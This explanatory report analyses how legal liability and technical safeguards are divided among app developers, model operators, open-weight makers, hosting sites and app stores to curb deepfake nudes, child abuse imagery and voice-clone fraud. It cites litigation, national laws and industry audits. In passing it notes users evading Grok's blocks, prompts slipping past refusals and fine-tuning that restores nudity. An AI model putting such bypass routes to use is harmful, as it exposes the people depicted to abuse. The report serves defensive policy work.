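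Minnesota's argument against xAI's First Amendment claim could help xAI under Section 230. To show that xAI has no speech of its own at stake, the Attorney General's Office describes Grok's pictures as things that users create. But if users alone create them, the pictures look much more like information that somebody else provided, which is what Section 230 covers. The office even relies on *Dyroff v. Ultimate Software*, a 2019 case that the website's operator won under Section 230. xAI has the opposite problem, because calling the pictures its own expression would strengthen its First Amendment claim but make Section 230 harder to invoke later.

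A court could avoid the problem by treating the claim as one about product design. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), a federal appeals court let parents sue over a Snapchat filter that displayed a driver's speed, because their claim concerned the filter and not anything a user had posted. A claim about a missing nudity filter would fit that reasoning well.

### Knowledge and intent after *Cox v. Sony*

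Copyright law offers an analogy for when a company should answer for what its users do. Music companies sued Cox, an internet provider, for continuing to serve subscribers it knew had pirated songs, and a jury awarded them $1 billion. In March 2026, the Supreme Court ruled for Cox. It held that a provider is liable for contributing to infringement only if it intended people to use its service that way, and that knowing some customers infringe isn't enough. Intent requires that the provider encouraged infringement or offered a service tailored to it.

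Under a similar rule for fake nudes, a site that advertises "Undress Any Girl You Want" would be liable on both grounds. A face-swap app with no filter would probably not be liable, even if its developer had read the audit that found it unsafe. The rule would distinguish dishonest developers from careless ones, but it would give careless developers no reason to add a filter.

Minnesota's brief draws on *MGM v. Grokster*, a 2005 case against companies that distributed file-sharing software. The Supreme Court observed there that suing every infringer may be impossible, leaving the distributor as the only practical target. That reasoning helps the state explain why it targeted the tools. But the Court held Grokster's makers responsible because they had promoted infringement, and *Cox* has since made clear that knowing about infringement is not enough. Neither case limits what a state may write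 into a law on intimate images, so both matter here only as ways of thinking about fault.

### Suits against xAI, and xAI's suits against users

Victims are suing xAI without waiting for the Minnesota case. The Attorney General's Office lists a class action in California by five children who say that Grok turned their photographs into CSAM, two suits by Arkansas families, and one by a British member of Parliament. It also says that SpaceX, xAI's parent company, has set aside more than half a billion dollars for these and other claims. State attorneys general also sued in November.

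These are allegations, and the amount set aside doesn't predict who will win. A 2025 Florida ruling, which the office also cites, may help the plaintiffs because it treated a companion chatbot app as a product and allowed a product liability claim over it to proceed. If courts treat image editors the same way, the plaintiffs can ask whether a safer design was available, and xAI would have to explain why its rivals' models refused the Reuters prompts.

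xAI is also suing some of its own users, alleging that they got around its technical blocks. Such a case may deter others, and unlike a victim who has never met the person responsible, xAI has account records. But the suit comes after the picture exists, and suspending the account after the first abusive request would be cheaper and faster.

In its complaint against Minnesota, xAI says that in 2026 it suspended 50,000 accounts and sent more than 70,000 reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, and that 244 arrests followed. The company evidently knows a good deal about its users. SpaceX nevertheless warned investors that it may lack insight into, or control over, what third parties do with its AI. This warning is more plausible when developers use Grok through its API than when people use it while logged in to X.

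### Cloned voices

Voice actors Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage say that Lovo bought recordings of their voices through a freelance marketplace, on the understanding that they were for research, and sold clones under invented names. In July 2025 a federal judge in New York dismissed their trademark claims and most of their copyright claims. Copyright protects a recording, but not the sound of a person's voice. The judge let them pursue claims for breach of contract, deceptive practices and commercial use of their voices without permission.

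Liability matches control well in this case, because Lovo obtained the recordings, made the clones and sold them. The case is much less informative about a service whose customer ticks a box and then clones somebody without permission.

Tennessee's ELVIS Act, in force since July 2024, goes further. It protects a person's voice, including imitations of it, and makes liable anyone who distributes a tool whose "primary purpose or function" is to produce a person's likeness or voice without authorisation. A LoRA of one actress, or a downloadable model of one singer's voice, fits that description well. A general cloning service can argue that its main purpose is to copy voices with permission, even if it never checks for permission. The Act therefore covers some fine-tuners whom EU law may miss, but does little about weak consent checks.

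Section 230 makes an exception for intellectual property, but federal appeals courts disagree on whether the exception covers state rights in a person's likeness. A hosting site's liability under the ELVIS Act may therefore depend on where the victim sues.

The FTC's impersonation rule has applied since April 2024, but only to people who pose as a business or a government agency. It covers a scammer who clones a bank employee's voice to speak for the bank, but not one who clones a grandson's voice, although other fraud laws apply. In 2024 the FTC proposed extending the rule to impersonation of individuals. An earlier version of that idea would also have covered companies that supply goods or services while knowing, or having reason to know, that customers will use them for impersonation, which would have given voice cloning services a strong reason to check for consent. The FTC does not appear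 to have issued a final rule covering impersonation of individuals.

### Laws that give each layer its own duty

Australia, China, California and Britain name particular layers in their laws instead of leaving courts to fit them into general categories.

| Place | Who has the duty | What they must do or avoid | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | Model-hosting sites | Set and enforce terms against certain illegal uses | December 2024 |
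| China | Face and voice editing services and their technical suppliers | Prompt users to get the person's separate consent | January 2023 |
| China | App stores | Check safety filings, and later labelling | January 2023 and September 2025 |
| California | Large AI providers | Add hidden origin data and offer a detector | August 2026 |
| California | Model-hosting sites | Not knowingly offer generators that lack the required origin data | January 2027 |
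| Britain | People who make or request fake intimate images of adults | A criminal offence | February 2026 |
| Britain | Makers and suppliers of abuse-image generators and nudification tools | Criminal offences | Passed in 2026; start dates vary |

#### Australia

Australia's industry standard has a category for model-hosting sites such as Hugging Face, which it calls "model distribution platforms". Operators of high-risk generators have separate duties to build in safeguards. The maximum penalty is A$49.5 million.

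In November 2025 Australia's regulator, eSafety, announced that Hugging Face had changed its terms after hearing eSafety's concerns. Uploaders must now take steps to reduce the risk that people will use their models to make CSAM or terrorist material, and Hugging Face must act if it learns that they haven't. eSafety also said that a company behind several popular nudify services had blocked Australians after an official warning.

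These results, achieved without a trial, show that a regulator can influence a hosting site based abroad. But the standard focuses on illegal material such as CSAM, so it helps a woman much less against a LoRA that depicts her as an adult. New terms also do little about files with no description, which were Hugging Face's main difficulty in applying its existing consent policy.

#### China

China's deep-synthesis rules divide duties between the service that deals with users and the "technical supporter" that supplies its technology. If either offers a tool for editing faces or voices, it must prompt users to notify the person whose face or voice is being edited and to get that person's separate consent. The service must also verify users' identities and review their inputs and the system's outputs.

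The prompt is like the checkbox that four of the voice cloning companies in the Consumer Reports test relied on, and a dishonest user can ignore it just as easily. Identity checks make such a user easier to trace, but they considerably reduce everyone's privacy.

App stores must check that these apps have completed the required safety assessments and filings, and must remove apps that break the rules. Since September 2025 they have also had to ask whether an app generates content with AI and check its labelling arrangements. These duties are clear but mostly involve checking paperwork, and the audit of face-swap apps found that paperwork doesn't reveal which apps lack a filter.

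#### California

The California AI Transparency Act applies to generative AI providers with more than a million monthly users. Since 2 August 2026 they have had to embed hidden information about origin in the pictures their systems generate and provide a free tool for reading it. They must also require licensees to keep this function. If a provider learns that a licensee has removed it, the provider must revoke the licence within 96 hours. A provider that has released a model's weights openly can revoke the licence but can't retrieve copies that others have downloaded.

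The 2025 amendment adds duties for large online platforms and model-hosting sites from 1 January 2027, and for makers of cameras and other recording devices a year later. All of these duties concern where a picture came from, so a nudify service could comply fully and still generate fake nude images of real people.

Another California law, in force since January 2026, is closer to prevention. It allows claims against companies that knowingly provide services to a deepfake pornography site, and presumes that a company knows if it continues for more than 30 days after receiving evidence. Victims and public prosecutors can use the law to pressure web hosts and payment firms, which can disrupt a site even if they never see its pictures.

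#### Britain

In England and Wales, making a fake intimate image of an adult without consent has been a crime since February 2026, even if nobody shares it, and so has asking someone else to make one. These offences cover private users, whom the EU ban and the Take It Down Act leave out.

The Crime and Policing Act 2026 makes it an offence to make, possess or supply an "image-generator" that somebody has made or adapted to produce child sexual abuse images, with a maximum sentence of five years. The term includes information in electronic form, so it should cover a LoRA file as well as a complete program. Another offence covers nudification tools. Ministers can bring parts of an Act into force on different dates, so a company needs to check when each offence starts.

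A legal test based on what a tool was made or adapted to do works well for specialist nudify apps and abusive LoRAs, but poorly for general-purpose editing tools, whose makers can point to many lawful uses. Those general-purpose tools made the Grok scandal possible, so Britain still relies on other rules, including its online safety law, to make their operators install filters.

### Where liability and control come apart

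The clearest mismatch in American law is between the app that makes a fake nude and the social network where it appears. Under the Take It Down Act, the network must remove the picture within 48 hours of a valid request and can face a penalty if it doesn't. The app could have refused the photograph, but it may have no duty under the Act as long as it gives the result only to its customer.

Voice cloning has a similar gap. After the Biden robocall, the consultant and the carrier faced penalties, but the service that made the clone did not. If the caller is an anonymous scammer abroad, the service may be the only identifiable company that had a chance to ask for consent. Federal law still doesn't require the service to ask for it.

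Open-weight models can produce the opposite mismatch, in which a maker is liable for misuse it can no longer prevent. If a Minnesota court decided that a maker still "owns" every downloaded copy, the maker could owe up to $500,000 for a picture made on a stranger's computer. The threat of liability could affect only the maker's next release.

App stores and model-hosting sites can't refuse an individual picture, but they can test an app or block a LoRA of a real person before thousands of people download it. If they don't, Section 230 protects them from many legal claims in the United States. Australia and China have given them duties of their own, but neither country requires a test that would show whether an ordinary face-swap app accepts a nude photograph.

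## Assigning the duties and checking that they hold

A regulator or company dividing safeguards among the layers can start from the routes people take to misuse the models. Starting from a list of companies is riskier, because each company can have a reasonable duty while one route has no safeguard.

1. List the routes. For a fake nude, these include face-swap apps, nudify sites, chatbots that edit pictures, and open-weight models on home computers.
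2. Estimate what share of attempts takes each route.
3. On each route, put a control at the last point where a company sees the content and can refuse it.
4. Add a control further upstream if the company at that point may be careless or hostile.
5. Name who answers if the control fails.
6. Set a test that would reveal a failure, and decide when to repeat it.

Nobody has measured the shares in step 2, so an estimate has to combine partial evidence, such as victims' reports, counts of refused requests and traffic to nudify sites. For open-weight models, Mai and colleagues point to download counts and uploaders' sample images. But uploaders can falsify both, and neither is available when people trade files in private groups. A surviving watermark in a picture on a seized device can also show which model made it. A range such as "5 to 30 percent" reflects the uncertainty better than a single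 figure.

Step 3 favours the last company because it usually knows most about the request. A face-swap developer has the uploads and the finished picture, and it knows that its customers don't need nudity. The operator of a general image model may also serve medical publishers, so it can't refuse nudity as freely.

Step 4 depends on why the last company might fail. Srikumar and colleagues separate reckless use of a model, which comes from misguided or uninformed decisions, from deliberate misuse, such as stripping out a safeguard. A careless developer may install a filter once its supplier insists, but for a nudify site, the companies that supply its model, payments or hosting have to apply the control. Ding and Suresh (2025), in *The Malicious Technical Ecosystem*, count nearly 200 "nudifying" programs that, along with open-source face-swapping models, let people without technical skill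 make fakes within minutes. They argue that current governance methods fail to regulate these tools effectively. A plan that assumes cooperation at every layer would also fail to control them.

The company named in step 5 should have the power to fix the control and be within reach of a court. If no company meets both conditions, the plan needs to name two parties, one to run the control and another to compensate victims when it fails.

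### Calculating what gets through

The share of attempts that still succeed, R, is a sum over the routes:

R = Σ sᵢ × (1 − pᵢ₁) × (1 − pᵢ₂) × …

Here sᵢ is the share of attempts that take route i, and each p is the stop rate of one control on that route, or the fraction of attempts it blocks. The following figures are invented.

| Route | Attempts | Stop rate | Blocked | Successful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
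| Apps | 70 | 90% | 63 | 7 |
| Hosted models | 20 | 95% | 19 | 1 |
| Local open-weight models | 10 | 0% | 0 | 10 |
| Total | 100 | | 82 | 18 |

This result is too optimistic if blocked users try something else. If a third of the 82 blocked attempts move to local models and succeed, the total rises by about 27 fakes to about 45. The filters still prevent more than half of the misuse, but about 37 of the 45 fakes now come from local models.

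Which improvement is worth funding depends on how many blocked attempts move to local tools. Raising the app filters' stop rate from 90 to 99 percent would cut the total only from 45 to about 41, because a third of the newly blocked attempts would also move. If hosting sites and search engines instead made the local tools harder to find, so that only a sixth of blocked attempts moved, the total would fall to about 32. Thorn's *Safety by Design* (2025), a review by an American nonprofit that works against child sexual abuse, describes hosting and search as "untapped chokepoints". The calculation supports that description if displacement is common, but improving the app filters is the better choice if hardly anybody moves.

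The 90 percent figure also holds only if every app has a filter. If half of the 70 app attempts go through apps whose developers left it out, the apps let through 3.5 + 35 = 38.5 fakes instead of 7, and the total without displacement rises from 18 to 49.5.

An upstream filter can stop most of these fakes. If all these apps use hosted models whose operators block 80 percent of what reaches them, only 7.7 of the 38.5 fakes get through. The filter stops 30.8 fakes here but would stop only 5.6 if every developer had done its job, so most of its value comes from catching what careless developers let through. It has no effect on apps that run an open-weight model on their own servers.

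Multiplying the miss rates of two controls overstates protection when both fail on the same inputs. If the app's filter misses 10 percent and the operator's misses 20 percent, independent errors would let 2 percent through, or 1.4 of the 70. If every picture that gets past the app's filter also gets past the operator's, 10 percent get through and the second filter adds nothing. This could happen if both companies buy the same nudity detector. A limit on accounts that keep trying after a refusal makes a better second control, because it doesn't depend on recognising the picture that the first filter missed.

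*Reducing Risks Posed by Synthetic Content* (2024), a review by the US government's standards institute, NIST, covers filters on training data, prompts and outputs, as well as watermarks and other methods. It concludes that none is a complete solution on its own. It adds that users can bypass a prompt filter more easily in open-source image software than on a hosted service, which is why the example gives local models a stop rate of zero. A maker that suppresses nudity in the weights may achieve a rate above zero among users who never retrain the model.

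### The three main cases

| | Face-swap app | Voice cloning service | Open-weight image model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main control | Nudity filter on uploads and results | Spoken consent phrase, matched to the voice sample | Filtered training data and suppression of nudity before release |
| Backup | Hosted-model operator's filter; repeated tests by the app store | Blocking of scam scripts; tracing of clips to accounts | Hosting sites refuse LoRAs of real people; services that run the model add filters |
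| Who answers | The developer for the filter, the store for its tests | The service, including for clones sold through resellers | The maker for the release, hosting sites for files, operators for their services |
| What would show failure | AI-generated nudes get through more often than the agreed limit | A tester clones a colleague from an old recording | Ordinary prompts produce nudes, or a short fine-tuning run restores them |

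These assignments are recommendations, and current law doesn't impose all of them.

The open-weight model fits the procedure worst, because step 3 does not cover a copy that somebody runs at home. The backups reach only people who download add-on files from a site or use somebody else's service. Accepting an open release therefore means accepting some misuse that no later duty can prevent. The maker should estimate how much of this misuse to expect before publishing the weights.

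If a face-swap app runs on the phone, the only backup in the table that still applies is the store's tests.

### Setting a test that can fail

A test needs a pass mark and enough examples to support it. If a filter stops 90 percent of nude pictures and its errors are independent, the chance that it blocks n test pictures in a row is 0.9ⁿ, which falls below 5 percent at 29 pictures. The same confidence in a 95 percent stop rate requires 59 pictures without a miss, and 99 percent requires 299. Four pictures per app were enough to expose missing filters in the face-swap audit, but a filter whose developer promises 95 percent should be tested on more. One miss in 59 doesn't prove that the filter has fallen short, so a regulator should test more pictures before imposing a penalty.

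The choice of test pictures matters as much as their number. NIST warns that stress tests tend to focus on known weaknesses, and that defences that withstand one set of attacks sometimes fail against another. A tester can allow for this by keeping some of the pictures secret and replacing some for each test. The set should also include harmless pictures, because otherwise an app that refuses everything would score perfectly.

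Tests of consent safeguards have to examine the procedure, because no set of labelled pictures can measure whether a filter detects missing consent. A tester can check whether a voice-cloning service requires the spoken phrase, or whether a hosting site asks for proof of consent before it publishes a LoRA of a real person.

Testing whether a model can generate CSAM may break the law, and NIST reported that American companies had no legal immunity if their tests produced it. Testers can instead check separately whether a model can generate adult sexual content and realistic children, and how well it combines other concepts. Researchers haven't established how reliably these checks predict whether the model can generate CSAM. Britain's Crime and Policing Act 2026 lets the government authorise organisations to test models directly for CSAM and NCII, but Mai and colleagues reported in November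 that the scheme was not yet operating.

### Passing duties from one company to the next

A hosted-model operator can use its contract to require an app developer to do what the operator can't do itself. For restricted APIs, the Partnership on AI recommends that operators check customers' identity or eligibility, limit the rate of requests, publish terms that include enforcement procedures, and give developers instructions for safe use. Before giving a face-swap developer full access, for example, an operator could look up the company, try the app and read its advertising. Small developers may find these checks slow, so the operator could let them start immediately with the strictest filter and a low daily limit.

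The contract should also cover what happens after approval. It could require a nudity filter and an accurate identifying code for each end user, and give the operator **audit rights**, meaning permission to test the app without notice from an ordinary account and to inspect the filter's settings and refusal counts. These audits don't require customers' photographs. The Partnership on AI also asks operators to support outside audits, though it acknowledges that making them robust is still an open problem.

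Operators and developers have to share information with each other. An operator that serves fifty apps may notice an attack that each developer has seen only once, but only if the developers report it. The Partnership on AI recommends that operators notify partners of significant incidents. Recital 12 of the European Union's 2026 regulation suggests that providers which keep control of a system, for instance through a web interface, could have ways to track and report misuse.

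The UK government's *UK Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* offers a model for warnings. If developers find a security threat they can't resolve, they must tell the companies that operate the system, which must then tell users. The warning should describe the risk, its possible effects and what to do about it. A model maker could use the same form to tell app developers that requests for see-through clothing still get past its refusals, and that they should check generated images. It should send the exact wording of these requests only to developers it has identified, because abusers could copy it from a public warning.

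Abuse reports that include the pictures would spread them further. A perceptual hash, a short code that stays roughly the same when somebody crops or compresses a picture, lets another company look for copies without receiving the original. NIST cautions that software can reconstruct images from some of these hashes, so companies have to protect the hashes too.

Deadlines make a report hard to ignore. A contract might give the developer one day to suspend an abusive account and seven days to repair a filter. If the developer misses the second deadline, the operator could impose its strictest filter on the whole app, and cut the app off after another week. The intermediate step matters because an operator may be reluctant to cut off an app's innocent users. OpenAI has said it bans API developers for repeated violations of its child-safety and other policies. This rule would be easier to check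 if the contract stated how many violations, over what period, lead to a ban.

The woman in the photograph isn't a party to these contracts and usually can't enforce them, so the law still has to establish who is accountable to her. The contracts also cover only companies that need something from each other, which leaves out most people who download open weights.

### Whether companies kept their Safety by Design promises

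Thorn's *Safety by Design for Generative AI* (2024) is the most detailed published attempt to divide such duties in advance. It groups safeguards by stage (developing, deploying or maintaining a model) and assigns each to one or more of AI developers, AI providers, data-hosting platforms, social platforms and search engines. It also estimates how much each safeguard would achieve and whether one company can adopt it alone. The programme covers child sexual abuse but not adult NCII or voice fraud, though it still shows how AI companies treat voluntary promises about misuse.

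Eleven companies had signed up by the first annual report. Thorn recommended that all signatories report every quarter, according to Portnoff's *Safety by Design Three-Month Progress Report*. Civitai, Invoke and Metaphysic, which makes AI video for film studios, did so. The other eight, including Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, reported once a year.

*Safety by Design* (Portnoff and Simpson, 2025) compiles the results up to April 2025. Companies answered a survey or supplied links to their own reports, and Thorn audited neither. Thorn compared a company's answers with its promises only if the company agreed. For the promises on developing and deploying models, the published comparisons cover Civitai, Invoke, Metaphysic and Mistral AI. They don't cover Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI or Stability AI, so readers can't tell whether those companies had fewer gaps.

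All four companies in the comparisons had gaps:

- Civitai did not test uploaded models for their ability to produce CSAM before hosting them. It had removed 282 models after discovering that they could, and put 15 back with safeguards.
- Invoke, which runs an image-generation service, screened prompts but not uploaded or finished pictures.
- Metaphysic had carried out only two trial rounds of stress tests.
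- Mistral AI did not screen the output of its hosted models for CSAM.

Companies also reported what they had blocked. Civitai counted 338,292 prompts that broke its rules on child exploitation and 191 generated images that its reviewers confirmed as CSAM. Its filters were working on a large scale, but calculating the share of attempts they stopped also requires the number that got through. Civitai said its output detectors were only 75 to 80 percent accurate, so they may have missed some abusive output. Invoke said it had found no case in which its system missed an abusive prompt and failed to report the user, but a company that relies on its own detector will seldom find what the detector misses.

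The evidence suggests that several signatories did substantial work, but no outsider has established that any of them kept every promise. Thorn listed the value of independent evaluation among its lessons from the first year. In December 2025 it published a further protocol with Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), and Thorn (2025) says its work on standards is meant to make safeguards "measurable and auditable".

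### How these arrangements usually fail

Companies often rely on a safeguard at another layer without checking it. Mistral AI offered customers an image generator that used Black Forest Labs' models. Portnoff and Simpson recorded no gap in Mistral AI's own stress tests, partly because it had no image model of its own to test. But Mistral AI had not confirmed what Black Forest Labs did to limit CSAM or whether those measures worked, though they may have. Civitai likewise had no gap under stress tests of its own models, because it makes no models, but thousands of people who upload models there had not promised to test them. Srikumar and colleagues describe this as responsibility "falling through the cracks", and note that poor documentation makes it worse. A company that buys or hosts a model should have to obtain the test results, or run the tests itself, before customers can use the model.

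Another common failure is to test only at launch. Thorn recommends stress tests throughout development and again after any substantial update that increases the risk. App developers should likewise retest after changing models, loosening a filter or adding an animation tool. They should also retest after a confirmed report of abuse, and every quarter to catch changes that nobody announced. For open-weight models, AISI's *Our approach to tackling AI-generated child sexual abuse material* warns that checks on base models before release can't fully prevent misuse. Hosting sites therefore need to test the modified versions that people upload later. Civitai said it lacked the hardware to test every model. It could start with the most downloaded ones.

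Terms of service fail when nobody enforces them, as happened with Hugging Face's consent policy and the terms of many face-swap apps. A regulator can check enforcement by asking how many accounts or developers a company warned, restricted and removed in the past year, and how long each case took. The Partnership on AI recommends publishing such totals. If an operator has thousands of developers and no suspensions, the developers may be unusually compliant, but a few test requests sent through their apps would show whether the operator has been monitoring for misuse.
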